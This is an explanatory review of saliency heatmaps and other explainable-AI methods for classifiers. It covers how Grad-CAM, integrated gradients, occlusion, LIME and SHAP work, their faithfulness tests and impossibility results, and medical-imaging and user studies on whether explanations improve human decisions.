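# Heatmaps and their alternatives: which explanations help people use a classifier's output?

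## What is an explanation for, and how can we tell whether it helped?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a patient record or a paragraph of text, to one of a fixed set of classes. In many settings, the classifier produces an answer and a person makes the decision, an arrangement known as decision support. Most modern classifiers compute their answers from so many learned numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it. The field of explainable AI has therefore developed methods that provide some explanation alongside the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether these explanations improve people's decisions, and the design of those experiments matters a great deal.

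Take a classifier that reads chest X-rays. A doctor opens a patient's image and sees "pneumonia, 0.82" beside it. The number is the confidence score, which people often read as a probability. Six kinds of explanation could accompany it:

- A heatmap, or saliency map, would colour the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the answer, using scores from a feature attribution method.
- An example-based explanation would put a few earlier X-rays that resemble this one next to it, with their confirmed diagnoses.
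- A counterfactual explanation would show a small change to the image, such as a clearer patch in the lower lung, that would turn "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia".
- A reliability record would give the share of past answers with scores near 0.82 that turned out to be correct.
- A concept-based explanation would name features that doctors already use, such as "consolidation" (lung tissue full of fluid instead of air).
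- A natural-language rationale would give reasons for the answer in a sentence or two.

People want explanations of a classifier's output for different reasons. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient and, over some months, would also like to learn when to trust the classifier. A developer is looking for faults in the model, and a patient or a regulator may want grounds for contesting a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers often test explanation methods without first asking what the explanation is for. Showing that an explanation helps with one task tells us little about whether it helps with another. For example, suppose a heatmap highlights a metal marker that one hospital's staff place in the corner of their X-rays. This alerts the developer that the classifier may be recognising the hospital rather than the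 disease, but it may not help the doctor decide whether to treat the patient.

We consider two purposes of an explanation here, helping people decide the case at hand and helping them learn when to trust the classifier. Help with the case at hand should improve people's decisions immediately, while learning when to trust the classifier should improve their decisions on later cases. Explanations used to find faults or contest decisions need other tests, and one that doesn't help the doctor may still be useful for those purposes.

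An explanation may not improve a decision at all. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the image and the classifier's answer, and knows how both relate to the disease, gains nothing from an explanation that software derives from those two things. A heatmap, for example, adds no information that wasn't already in the image. But real doctors overlook things, and an explanation can help by drawing their attention to what they missed, so its value depends on the person as well as the method.

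Researchers can also use the same framework to estimate, before they recruit anyone, the most that an explanation could improve decisions. In a demonstration on hospital records and chest X-rays, the task was to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that found disease scored 1, a needless biopsy scored 0 and no biopsy scored 0.5. Perfect use of the available information raised the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over that of an agent who knew only how common the disease was. When the maximum possible gain is close to zero, no explanation can help much and a trial is hardly worth running.

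### The comparison group

Suppose a doctor judges 70 of 100 X-rays correctly when working alone, and 80 when shown the classifier's answer with a heatmap. The classifier's answer alone might have produced the whole improvement, so we can't tell whether the heatmap helped by comparing these doctors with unaided ones.

The remedy is to include a prediction-only group, which sees the classifier's answer but no explanation. Subtracting this group's accuracy from that of people who also see the explanation gives the explanation's own contribution, which can be negative. The measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from several studies and found that people given answers with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standardised mean differences (the gap between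 two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores), but outperformed people given only the answers by 0.09. Many studies include neither baseline. Haag had to exclude 82 reports because they lacked a control group, and ended up with 27.

Even a comparison with a prediction-only group can't show whether people gained from the explanation's content or merely from its presence. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlighting carries no information about a review, so much of the gain probably came from people following the classifier more often.

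### Following right advice and wrong advice

That possibility is why we should look at two kinds of mistake separately. Overreliance means following the classifier when it is wrong, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because the classifier output "pneumonia, 0.82". Automation bias is the tendency to make this mistake. Underreliance means rejecting the classifier when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning.

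An invented example shows how they combine. The classifier is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Users who see only its answer accept 90% of the 80 right answers and reject 40% of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes/no answer always leaves the right one, so these users make 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. With more than two classes, rejecting a wrong answer might not lead to the right one. In the other two rows of the table, users also see an explanation.

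| What users see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answer alone | 90%, or 72 | 40%, or 8 | 80 |
| An explanation that makes them more trusting | 95%, or 76 | 20%, or 4 | 80 |
| An explanation that helps them tell right from wrong | 95%, or 76 | 50%, or 10 | 86 |

The more trusting users gain four correct decisions and lose four, so their score stays at 80, the same score they would get by accepting every answer from the classifier unread. The last row is the only one where the final decisions are better than they would have been without human involvement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call this complementarity in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

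If the classifier is right in a share *p* of cases, and users accept a share *a* of its right answers and reject a share *r* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. When *p* is 0.8, raising *a* by one percentage point adds as much accuracy as raising *r* by four points. When *p* is 0.95, it adds as much as raising *r* by nineteen. So the better the classifier, the more easily an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by getting users to accept more of its answers, even if they catch fewer of its errors. Similarly, Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong raise their expected accuracy by following more of it, without any improvement in their judgement.

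Counting how often people agree with the classifier is no better as a measure. In the table, users agree with it in 84, 92 and 86 cases. The first and last groups differ by only two agreements but by six correct decisions. In a starker example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right 7 times in 10 and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person's final accuracy is 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which seven they accept.

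Researchers have not settled on one way of counting reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the definitions above, which compare only the classifier's answer with the final decision. Another ten also recorded what each person thought before seeing the advice. This matters because a doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia and then sees "pneumonia, 0.82" agrees with the classifier without relying on it. With the first opinion on record, researchers can count how often people dropped a wrong opinion for right advice, and how often they kept a right opinion against wrong advice. Asking for a first opinion makes the experiment somewhat less realistic because, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, many real decisions include no separate first judgement, and people who commit to one may cling to it.

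Accuracy also treats every error as equally bad, but a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics do different amounts of harm. A study can account for this by scoring outcomes, as in the biopsy example. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies this approach to reliance by measuring the payoff people lose when they rely on the AI too much or too little. Measuring how far their reliance is from the ideal level can mislead, because in some tasks quite different levels of reliance earn nearly the same payoff.

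### Why ratings and guessing tasks are weak substitutes

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust the system or find the explanation satisfying. But trust is an attitude, and it may not match how people behave. A doctor short of time may follow a system she distrusts, and a confident one may overrule a system he rates highly. More importantly, higher trust helps only when the system's answer is right. The users in the second row of the table might well give the explanation excellent ratings. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

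Medical imaging has a similar gap. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Clinicians often had better opinions of systems that used feature attribution, the family that includes heatmaps, but its relation to their decisions was less clear. This isn't evidence that heatmaps fail, because studies often didn't measure decisions. Haag, whose search extended well beyond medicine, excluded 101 reports because they contained no quantitative measure of how well people did the task.

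A second shortcut is the proxy task, which asks people to guess the classifier's answer, on the assumption that anyone who can predict a system must understand it. Correctly predicting that the classifier will report pneumonia doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient has it. The task also forces people to study the explanation, which a busy person making a decision can ignore.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both of these evaluation methods against real decisions. American adults recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 24 pictures of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong on a quarter of them. It gave one kind of explanation for half of the pictures and another for the rest: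 four similar plates, or a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. They guessed equally well whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients (64% correct), but they trusted the AI more with the similar plates, which 62% preferred. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw its recommendation alone and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists instead, and they also trusted the AI more with them (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale).

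The ingredient lists also protected people less against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. When it was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Weighting these figures by how often the AI was right gives about 74% and 73% overall, so reporting only total accuracy would have hidden the difference in how people did when the AI was wrong. The proxy task didn't reveal that difference either, and people's ratings favored the ingredient lists.

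In the decision experiment, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation added. Explanations therefore appear to add six points when compared with the recommendation alone, but 28 when compared with no AI, because that figure includes the 22 points gained from the recommendation. The evidence for the six-point gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated some 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of them in the prediction-only group. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of explanation on wrong advice is stronger, since each person saw both, and Buçinca and colleagues report that a near-identical repeat of both experiments gave the same main results. However, the participants were laypeople judging photographs of food, with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis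 found that 20 of the 22 later experiments they reviewed also used novices.

Asking people to think aloud, a standard method for studying software, may change how they use explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the decision task in person while speaking their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates. Participants in the proxy experiment had also preferred them, but those who made the same decisions in silence had not. The researchers suspect that talking through each choice made people examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

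## How is a heatmap made, and does it show what the classifier used?

Colouring a heatmap, usually with red for the highest scores and blue for the lowest, is easier than working out the scores. A classifier doesn't record how much each patch of an X-ray mattered to "pneumonia, 0.82", so a feature attribution method has to estimate it, and two methods can produce different maps for the same X-ray and the same answer. Most methods use gradients, cover parts of the image and measure how the classifier's output changes, or divide that output among the parts by a rule from game theory.

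### Gradients

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the classifier's score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Software can compute it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training. If *f*(*x*) is the pneumonia score for image *x*, the simplest heatmap is ∇*f*(*x*), a grid with one gradient per pixel.

These maps often look like speckle, and they can change a lot when the image barely changes. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) explain why with a one-layer model, *f*(*x*) = *H*(*w*·*x*). Here *w* holds the learned weights, and *H* is a curve that converts the weighted sum of the pixels into a score. The map is the gradient, *H*′(*w*·*x*)*w*, so it changes whenever the slope of *H* does. If the image changes by a distance *d*, the map can change by up to *d* multiplied by the squared length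 of *w* and by the sharpest bend in *H*. If *H* bends sharply, the model can give two nearly identical X-rays the same diagnosis but quite different heatmaps.

Bhusal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered to mislead it. The maps became sparser and less sensitive to noise, but the classifier's accuracy on ImageNette, a set of everyday photographs, fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

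A gradient can also be close to zero for something that matters. If the classifier is already almost certain of pneumonia, making a cloudy patch slightly cloudier hardly moves the score, although removing the patch would. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a blank image *u*, fades in the real one and averages the gradients along the way:

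IG(*x*) = (*x* − *u*) × ∫₀¹ ∇*f*(*u* + *t*(*x* − *u*)) d*t*

The resulting scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*u*), the difference between the real image's score and the blank's. Researchers call this completeness. The choice of blank affects the map. If the blank is black, a black pixel in the real image gets no credit, even if the classifier used it, because *x* − *u* is zero there.

### Grad-CAM

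Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is probably the method a doctor is most likely to encounter. Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) designed it for convolutional networks, which convert an image into progressively coarser grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map belongs to one channel, which detects one learned pattern, and each cell holds the strength of that pattern at one position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last set of feature maps, where the patterns are most complex but the grid still corresponds to places in the image.

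Write *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) for the value of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and *y* for the score of the class in question before the network converts it into a probability. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of *y* over the *Z* cells of that channel's map:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

A channel with a positive weight counts towards pneumonia and one with a negative weight counts against it. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps according to their weights and replaces every negative total with zero:

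*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Finally, software stretches *L* to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has two channels, with maps [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]] and weights 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1.0]]. Clipping the negatives to zero leaves [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]], so the heatmap is brightest at the lower right and fainter at the upper left. The upper-right cell contributed −0.6, the strongest evidence against pneumonia, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a cell that contributed nothing. A doctor therefore can't tell from the heatmap whether any part of the image counted against pneumonia.

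Averaging the gradients loses information too. A weight of 0.5 for the first channel could come from gradients of 0.5 in all four cells, or from a gradient of 2 in the upper-left cell and 0 in the others. In the second case, small changes in the lower-right cell don't affect the score, but Grad-CAM still makes that cell the brightest. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels. The problem doesn't arise in networks such as ResNet because they average each final map before computing the class scores, which gives every cell of a map the same gradient.

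The maps are also coarser than they look. A common version of ResNet reduces an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A small nodule may fit inside a single cell. The finished heatmap looks smooth because software interpolates between the 49 values to fill the image.

### Covering parts of the image

A more direct method, called occlusion, is to cover part of the image and measure how the classifier's score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the score at each position. If a classifier's pneumonia score falls from 0.82 to 0.40 when the square covers the lower left lung, that region gets an importance of 0.42. Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, but it requires running the classifier once for every position.

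Other methods hide many regions at once. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score based on which patches are visible. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation.

Occlusion fails when two regions carry the same evidence. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either lung alone is enough to produce the same score, covering one at a time leaves the score unchanged and both lungs appear unimportant. Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square can also create a kind of image that was absent from the classifier's training data, so part of any drop in the score may be due to the square itself rather than the loss of the evidence beneath it.

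### Sharing out the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the parts of the image, and the winnings are the classifier's score. Each part's share is the average amount it adds to the score when the parts are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

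For example, an X-ray might be divided into two parts, the lungs and a metal marker in the corner. The pneumonia score is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.50 with only the lungs visible, 0.30 with only the marker visible and 0.90 with both visible. The lungs add 0.40 if they are revealed first and 0.60 if they are revealed second, so their SHAP share is the average, 0.50. The marker adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.40 if it is revealed second, so its share is 0.30. The shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90, so SHAP also has the completeness property.

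For *n* parts, with *v*(*S*) as the score when only the parts in a set *S* are visible, the share of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Twenty parts already have more than a million possible sets, so practical versions group pixels into patches and estimate the shares from a sample or by a shortcut.

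Shapley values handle the patient with pneumonia in both lungs better than occlusion does. If the score is 0.10 with both lungs hidden and 0.90 with either or both visible, each lung gets 0.40 instead of the zero it got from occlusion. But a Shapley value is an average over many partly hidden images, most of which no doctor will ever see. A user would naturally ask how much the score falls when a region of the actual X-ray is hidden, and the Shapley value can differ from that amount. In the marker example, the lungs' share is 0.50, but hiding them lowers the score by 0.60.

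### What a perfect map would leave out

Even if one of these methods highlighted exactly the pixels that the classifier used, the user would know only where the evidence was, not what the classifier detected there or why it counted towards pneumonia.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made this objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They considered a pneumonia heatmap whose hottest area covered part of a lung and its surroundings. The classifier might have responded to cloudiness in the lung, which is a good reason to suspect pneumonia. It might equally have responded to the outline of the heart, or to a texture left by the scanner that has no medical meaning. All of these would produce the same red patch, so the user has to guess which feature the classifier used. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that people tend to assume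 it used whatever they themselves would have looked for there. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia finds cloudiness under the red patch and takes the map as confirmation.

Ghassemi and colleagues didn't test that prediction about users in an experiment. The first half of the argument doesn't need one, because a colour at a location can't distinguish two features that share the location. The objection doesn't always apply to a developer looking for faults, since knowing the location can be enough, as with the metal marker. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that use of explanation methods, but they reject reassuring a doctor about an individual patient with a map that highlights a plausible place.

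### Does the map change when the model does?

All of this assumed that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. Nobody can check this against a correct answer, because if we knew what the model used, we wouldn't need the map. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a faithful map should at least pass.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what a classifier has learned. The first replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depended on that learning should change. The second compares the maps of a network trained on the real labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise which label went with each image.

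Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network, largely failed. Its maps looked crisp and convincing, but they stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the upper layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

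Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test's outcome depends partly on the task. If each picture contains one object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object because there is nothing else to respond to. Their maps would then look alike even if the method represented each network accurately. Yona and Greenfeld built simple tasks and found that some of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusions could be due to their choice of images. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing isn't strong evidence for a method either, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong places.

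Numerical quality scores alone can't identify the best heatmap method, because the answer can depend on the kind of evaluation. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation on several mathematical measures and with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, although it had done badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Grad-CAM was the most useful for judging how accurate the classifier was, and the participants trusted all three methods about equally.

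### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some questions cannot be settled by a better algorithm within a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

The result assumes that the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for this image and for the baseline. It also assumes that the method is linear, so the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each. Finally, the set of models the user might be facing must include functions that can bend freely from place to place, as ordinary neural networks can.

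A user may want to know how the model behaves near this image, for example whether the score would rise if a patch became slightly brighter. For any rule that infers the answer from the attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often it is right when the true answer is yes and how often it is right when the true answer is no. In the worst case, these two rates add up to no more than 1, which is also the total for tossing a coin.

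An invented example with a single feature shows why. Two classifiers both give a score of 0.2 when a patch has brightness 0, the baseline, and 0.8 when it has brightness 5, the patient's actual value. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.6 for both, the difference between the two scores. At brightness 6, however, one classifier might give 0.9 and the other 0.3. The attribution can't reveal this difference because it measures only how the score changes between the baseline and the image, not how it would change if the patch became brighter still.

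The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that SHAP misleads users of any particular hospital's classifier. That classifier's behaviour may be much less extreme than the proof allows, but the attributions alone can't assure a user of this. The theorems also don't cover Grad-CAM or apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete and do give the slope at the image. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In the example, running the classifier once at brightness 6 answers the question that the attribution couldn't.

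### Agreement with radiologists

Medical researchers have mostly evaluated heatmaps by asking radiologists to mark the disease and measuring how well the coloured area matches. This is useful, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from the metal marker in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the marker and so disagree with the radiologist. A map that highlighted the cloudy lung instead would agree with the radiologist but be false, and it would be more dangerous because it would hide the classifier's fault. When a map differs from a radiologist's marking, the cause may be an inaccurate map or a mistake by the classifier. As Kares and colleagues note, critics of these localisation scores object that they can't separate the two kinds of error.

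The best-known benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022), compared seven heatmap methods on ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to measure how well human experts could match them. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the three radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Grad-CAM also localised better when the classifier was more confident. According to Ridley's news report on the study, *Solving the 'black box'*, the team concluded that heatmaps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

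Those classifiers were convolutional networks. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Small findings remain difficult for them. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models that match images to text, on 12,601 cases and 36 findings. Training on chest X-rays helped the models locate large, well-defined abnormalities, but they still did poorly on small, diffuse or overlapping ones.

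A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings and also, unlike earlier benchmarks, with simple templates that averaged where each finding usually appears. Many diseases usually appear in the same place, so a heatmap can match a radiologist's marking without using the individual X-ray. For example, a map that always highlights the middle of the chest will match the marking for an enlarged heart. The audit, accepted for the 2026 MICCAI medical imaging conference, covered four models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. It used three public collections of X-rays and an extra sample of patients with collapsed lungs.

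The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* that the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. The highlighted area was often where the disease usually occurs, rather than where it was in that patient. In atypical cases, the finding was far from its usual place, and only there did MAIRA-2 and MedGemma show localisation that depended on the image. The two LLaVA models did not show it even in those cases. A heatmap in the expected place is therefore weak evidence that the model located the disease, and most patients' findings are in the expected place.

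Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Beyond Diagnosis*, which tested how well general and medical models could locate abnormalities. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed anatomical position but struggled with those whose position varies.

The Hyderabad team also found that withholding diagnostic information made localisation worse. Its principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If he is right, the heatmap partly results from the diagnosis, and a user who treats it as independent support for that diagnosis is counting the same evidence twice.

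Two radiologists rated the heatmaps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's had better overlap scores. The researchers suggest that a radiologist wants to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map can be more useful than a tight one. With only two raters, this may partly reflect personal taste, and the ratings don't measure decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat overlap as a measure of usefulness either.

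### Covering the parts that matter

The Hyderabad audit compared maps with markings and averages, but finding out whether a map reflects what the model used requires altering the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this to study attention maps from several vision-language models, including three versions of MedGemma-4B. Attention maps are a kind of heatmap that developers can read directly from these models. As such a model writes its answer, it gives each patch of the image a weight that controls how much that patch feeds into the next step, and the map displays these weights.

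Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered the 256 patches one at a time and recorded how much covering each one changed the model's preference for its answer. This gave a second map, showing which patches mattered to the answer. They compared the two maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the patches in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, the correlations were −0.098, −0.050 and −0.168 for the main MedGemma versions and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

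These numbers are small, and on a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06. The safer conclusion is that attention maps contain almost no information about which patches mattered, not that they highlight the patches that mattered less. Other methods did no better on MedGemma. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the size of the shifts, and a method that hides random parts of the image had a correlation near zero.

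LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, was an apparent exception, with a correlation of +0.137 between its two maps, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering patches hardly affected its output, so the correlation was based on very small effects. A heatmap can't faithfully explain an answer if the model ignored the image.

Attention also failed to locate the disease. For the basic MedGemma, the radiologist's box on PadChest had a lower attention score (0.037) than the same box shifted sideways (0.042) or a randomly placed box far away (0.052). On Saporta and colleagues' validation images, no method for the vision-language models put more than 22% of its colour inside the radiologists' outlines.

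Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast this with two conventional X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines much better than shuffled maps did. The contrast is less sharp than their conclusion suggests, because one classifier's maps had about 21% of their colour inside the outlines, roughly the same as the best vision-language result, and the paper gives no patch-by-patch correlation for either classifier. The study is good evidence against trusting attention maps, but much weaker evidence that Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier is faithful.

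The covering test also has weaknesses, since covering one small patch may not matter when its neighbours contain the same evidence, and grey squares are unnatural. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* used a different method and reached a compatible result, finding that eight medical models often failed to base their answers on clinically relevant regions. Earlier work had found that such models can base their answers on the relevant regions of everyday photographs.

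Covering part of an image can be useful even without a heatmap. If an answer depends on the disease, covering the area that radiologists marked should often change it, and covering an irrelevant corner shouldn't. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports such a test on about 80 questions. MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 53 of 80 correctly. Covering the marked area changed 43% of those correct answers, while covering a corner changed 7.5%. LLaVA-Med-7B answered all 79 of its questions correctly, and none of its answers changed when the marked area was covered. A text-only version of MedGemma, which can't take images as input, answered 84% correctly. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show that a model used the X-ray.

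A model can also use the right region in one collection of images but not in another. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's box in X-rays given to CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. In the VinDr-CXR collection, covering the box shifted the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than covering the random area. In PadChest, the difference was 0.04, and the margin of error included zero. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier relies on the diseased area would have to run the test on its own X-rays.

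## Do people decide better when they see a heatmap?

In most experiments, adding a heatmap to a classifier's answer changed people's accuracy by only a few percentage points, and in some it made them less accurate. The results also depend on whether people are asked to predict what the classifier will do (the proxy task described earlier) or to judge the image themselves with the classifier's help.

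### Predicting what the classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 online participants to predict the output of a network that labels objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, they said whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in it, and they earned 50 pence for each right answer. They saw 12 similar photographs to help them predict. The network had labelled six correctly, missed the animal in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw a heatmap for each of the 12.

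The people with heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 right answers instead of 7.7. Tossing a coin would get 7 on average.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. The heatmaps had a clearer effect here, helping people notice more of the details that the maps highlighted. One of the study's sample maps highlighted the rails beneath a train, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise trains partly by their rails. But someone who knows this still can't easily tell whether the rails in a new photograph are clear enough for the network to report a train. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond explanations of single images.

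The choice of heatmap method can also affect how well people judge a classifier. Before running the three-method comparison described earlier, Kares and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that guided backpropagation would be the most useful to people, reasoning that human vision favours edges over surfaces. Grad-CAM turned out to be more useful. Some of the mathematical quality scores were related to how well people understood the classifier, but often in a counterintuitive way.

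Müller's (2024) *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, the largest collection of such experiments, reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications. All of them tested heatmaps made from real neural networks and measured what people did rather than what they thought of the maps. Some heatmaps improved performance, but often they made no difference or made people do worse. Heatmaps helped less often when people judged the image than when they judged the classifier.

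Müller also found that heatmaps usually helped people judge the classifier only when it was wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only when the classifier was right. The first pattern suits a developer looking for faults. The second is less useful to a doctor, who needs the most help when the classifier is wrong. We would also see this second pattern if heatmaps simply made people more willing to accept the classifier's answer.

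The review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, so a count of its results gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Müller also reports that the effects depended heavily on what each study compared the heatmap with.

### Adding a heatmap to the classifier's answer

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi, Guo and Hamarneh (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons each grade the gliomas in 25 MRI scans. Gliomas are brain tumours, and their grade describes how aggressive they are. The surgeons averaged 82.5% correct on their own, 87.7% when they saw the classifier's prediction and 88.5% when they saw a heatmap as well. The 5.2-point gain from the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further 0.8 points from the heatmap, or one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, weren't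 (p = 0.35).

A poor choice of heatmap probably doesn't explain this result, because the researchers tested how accurately 16 methods reflected the model before choosing SmoothGrad. This method averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image. But the heatmaps may have had little room to help, since the classifier was 88.0% accurate and the surgeons already matched that before they saw a heatmap. To do much better, they would have had to recognise the classifier's mistakes.

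Medical geneticists, who often diagnose rare conditions from a patient's face, gained no more from heatmaps than the neurosurgeons did. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed 31 geneticists photographs of 18 children, each with one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists first made a diagnosis from each photograph alone, then saw it again with the classifier's probabilities. On the second viewing, 13 randomly chosen geneticists also saw a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had each contributed.

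Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the group that saw only the probabilities and by 3.1 points in the heatmap group. There was no sign that the heatmaps helped, but there were too few participants and the results varied too much to conclude that they did harm.

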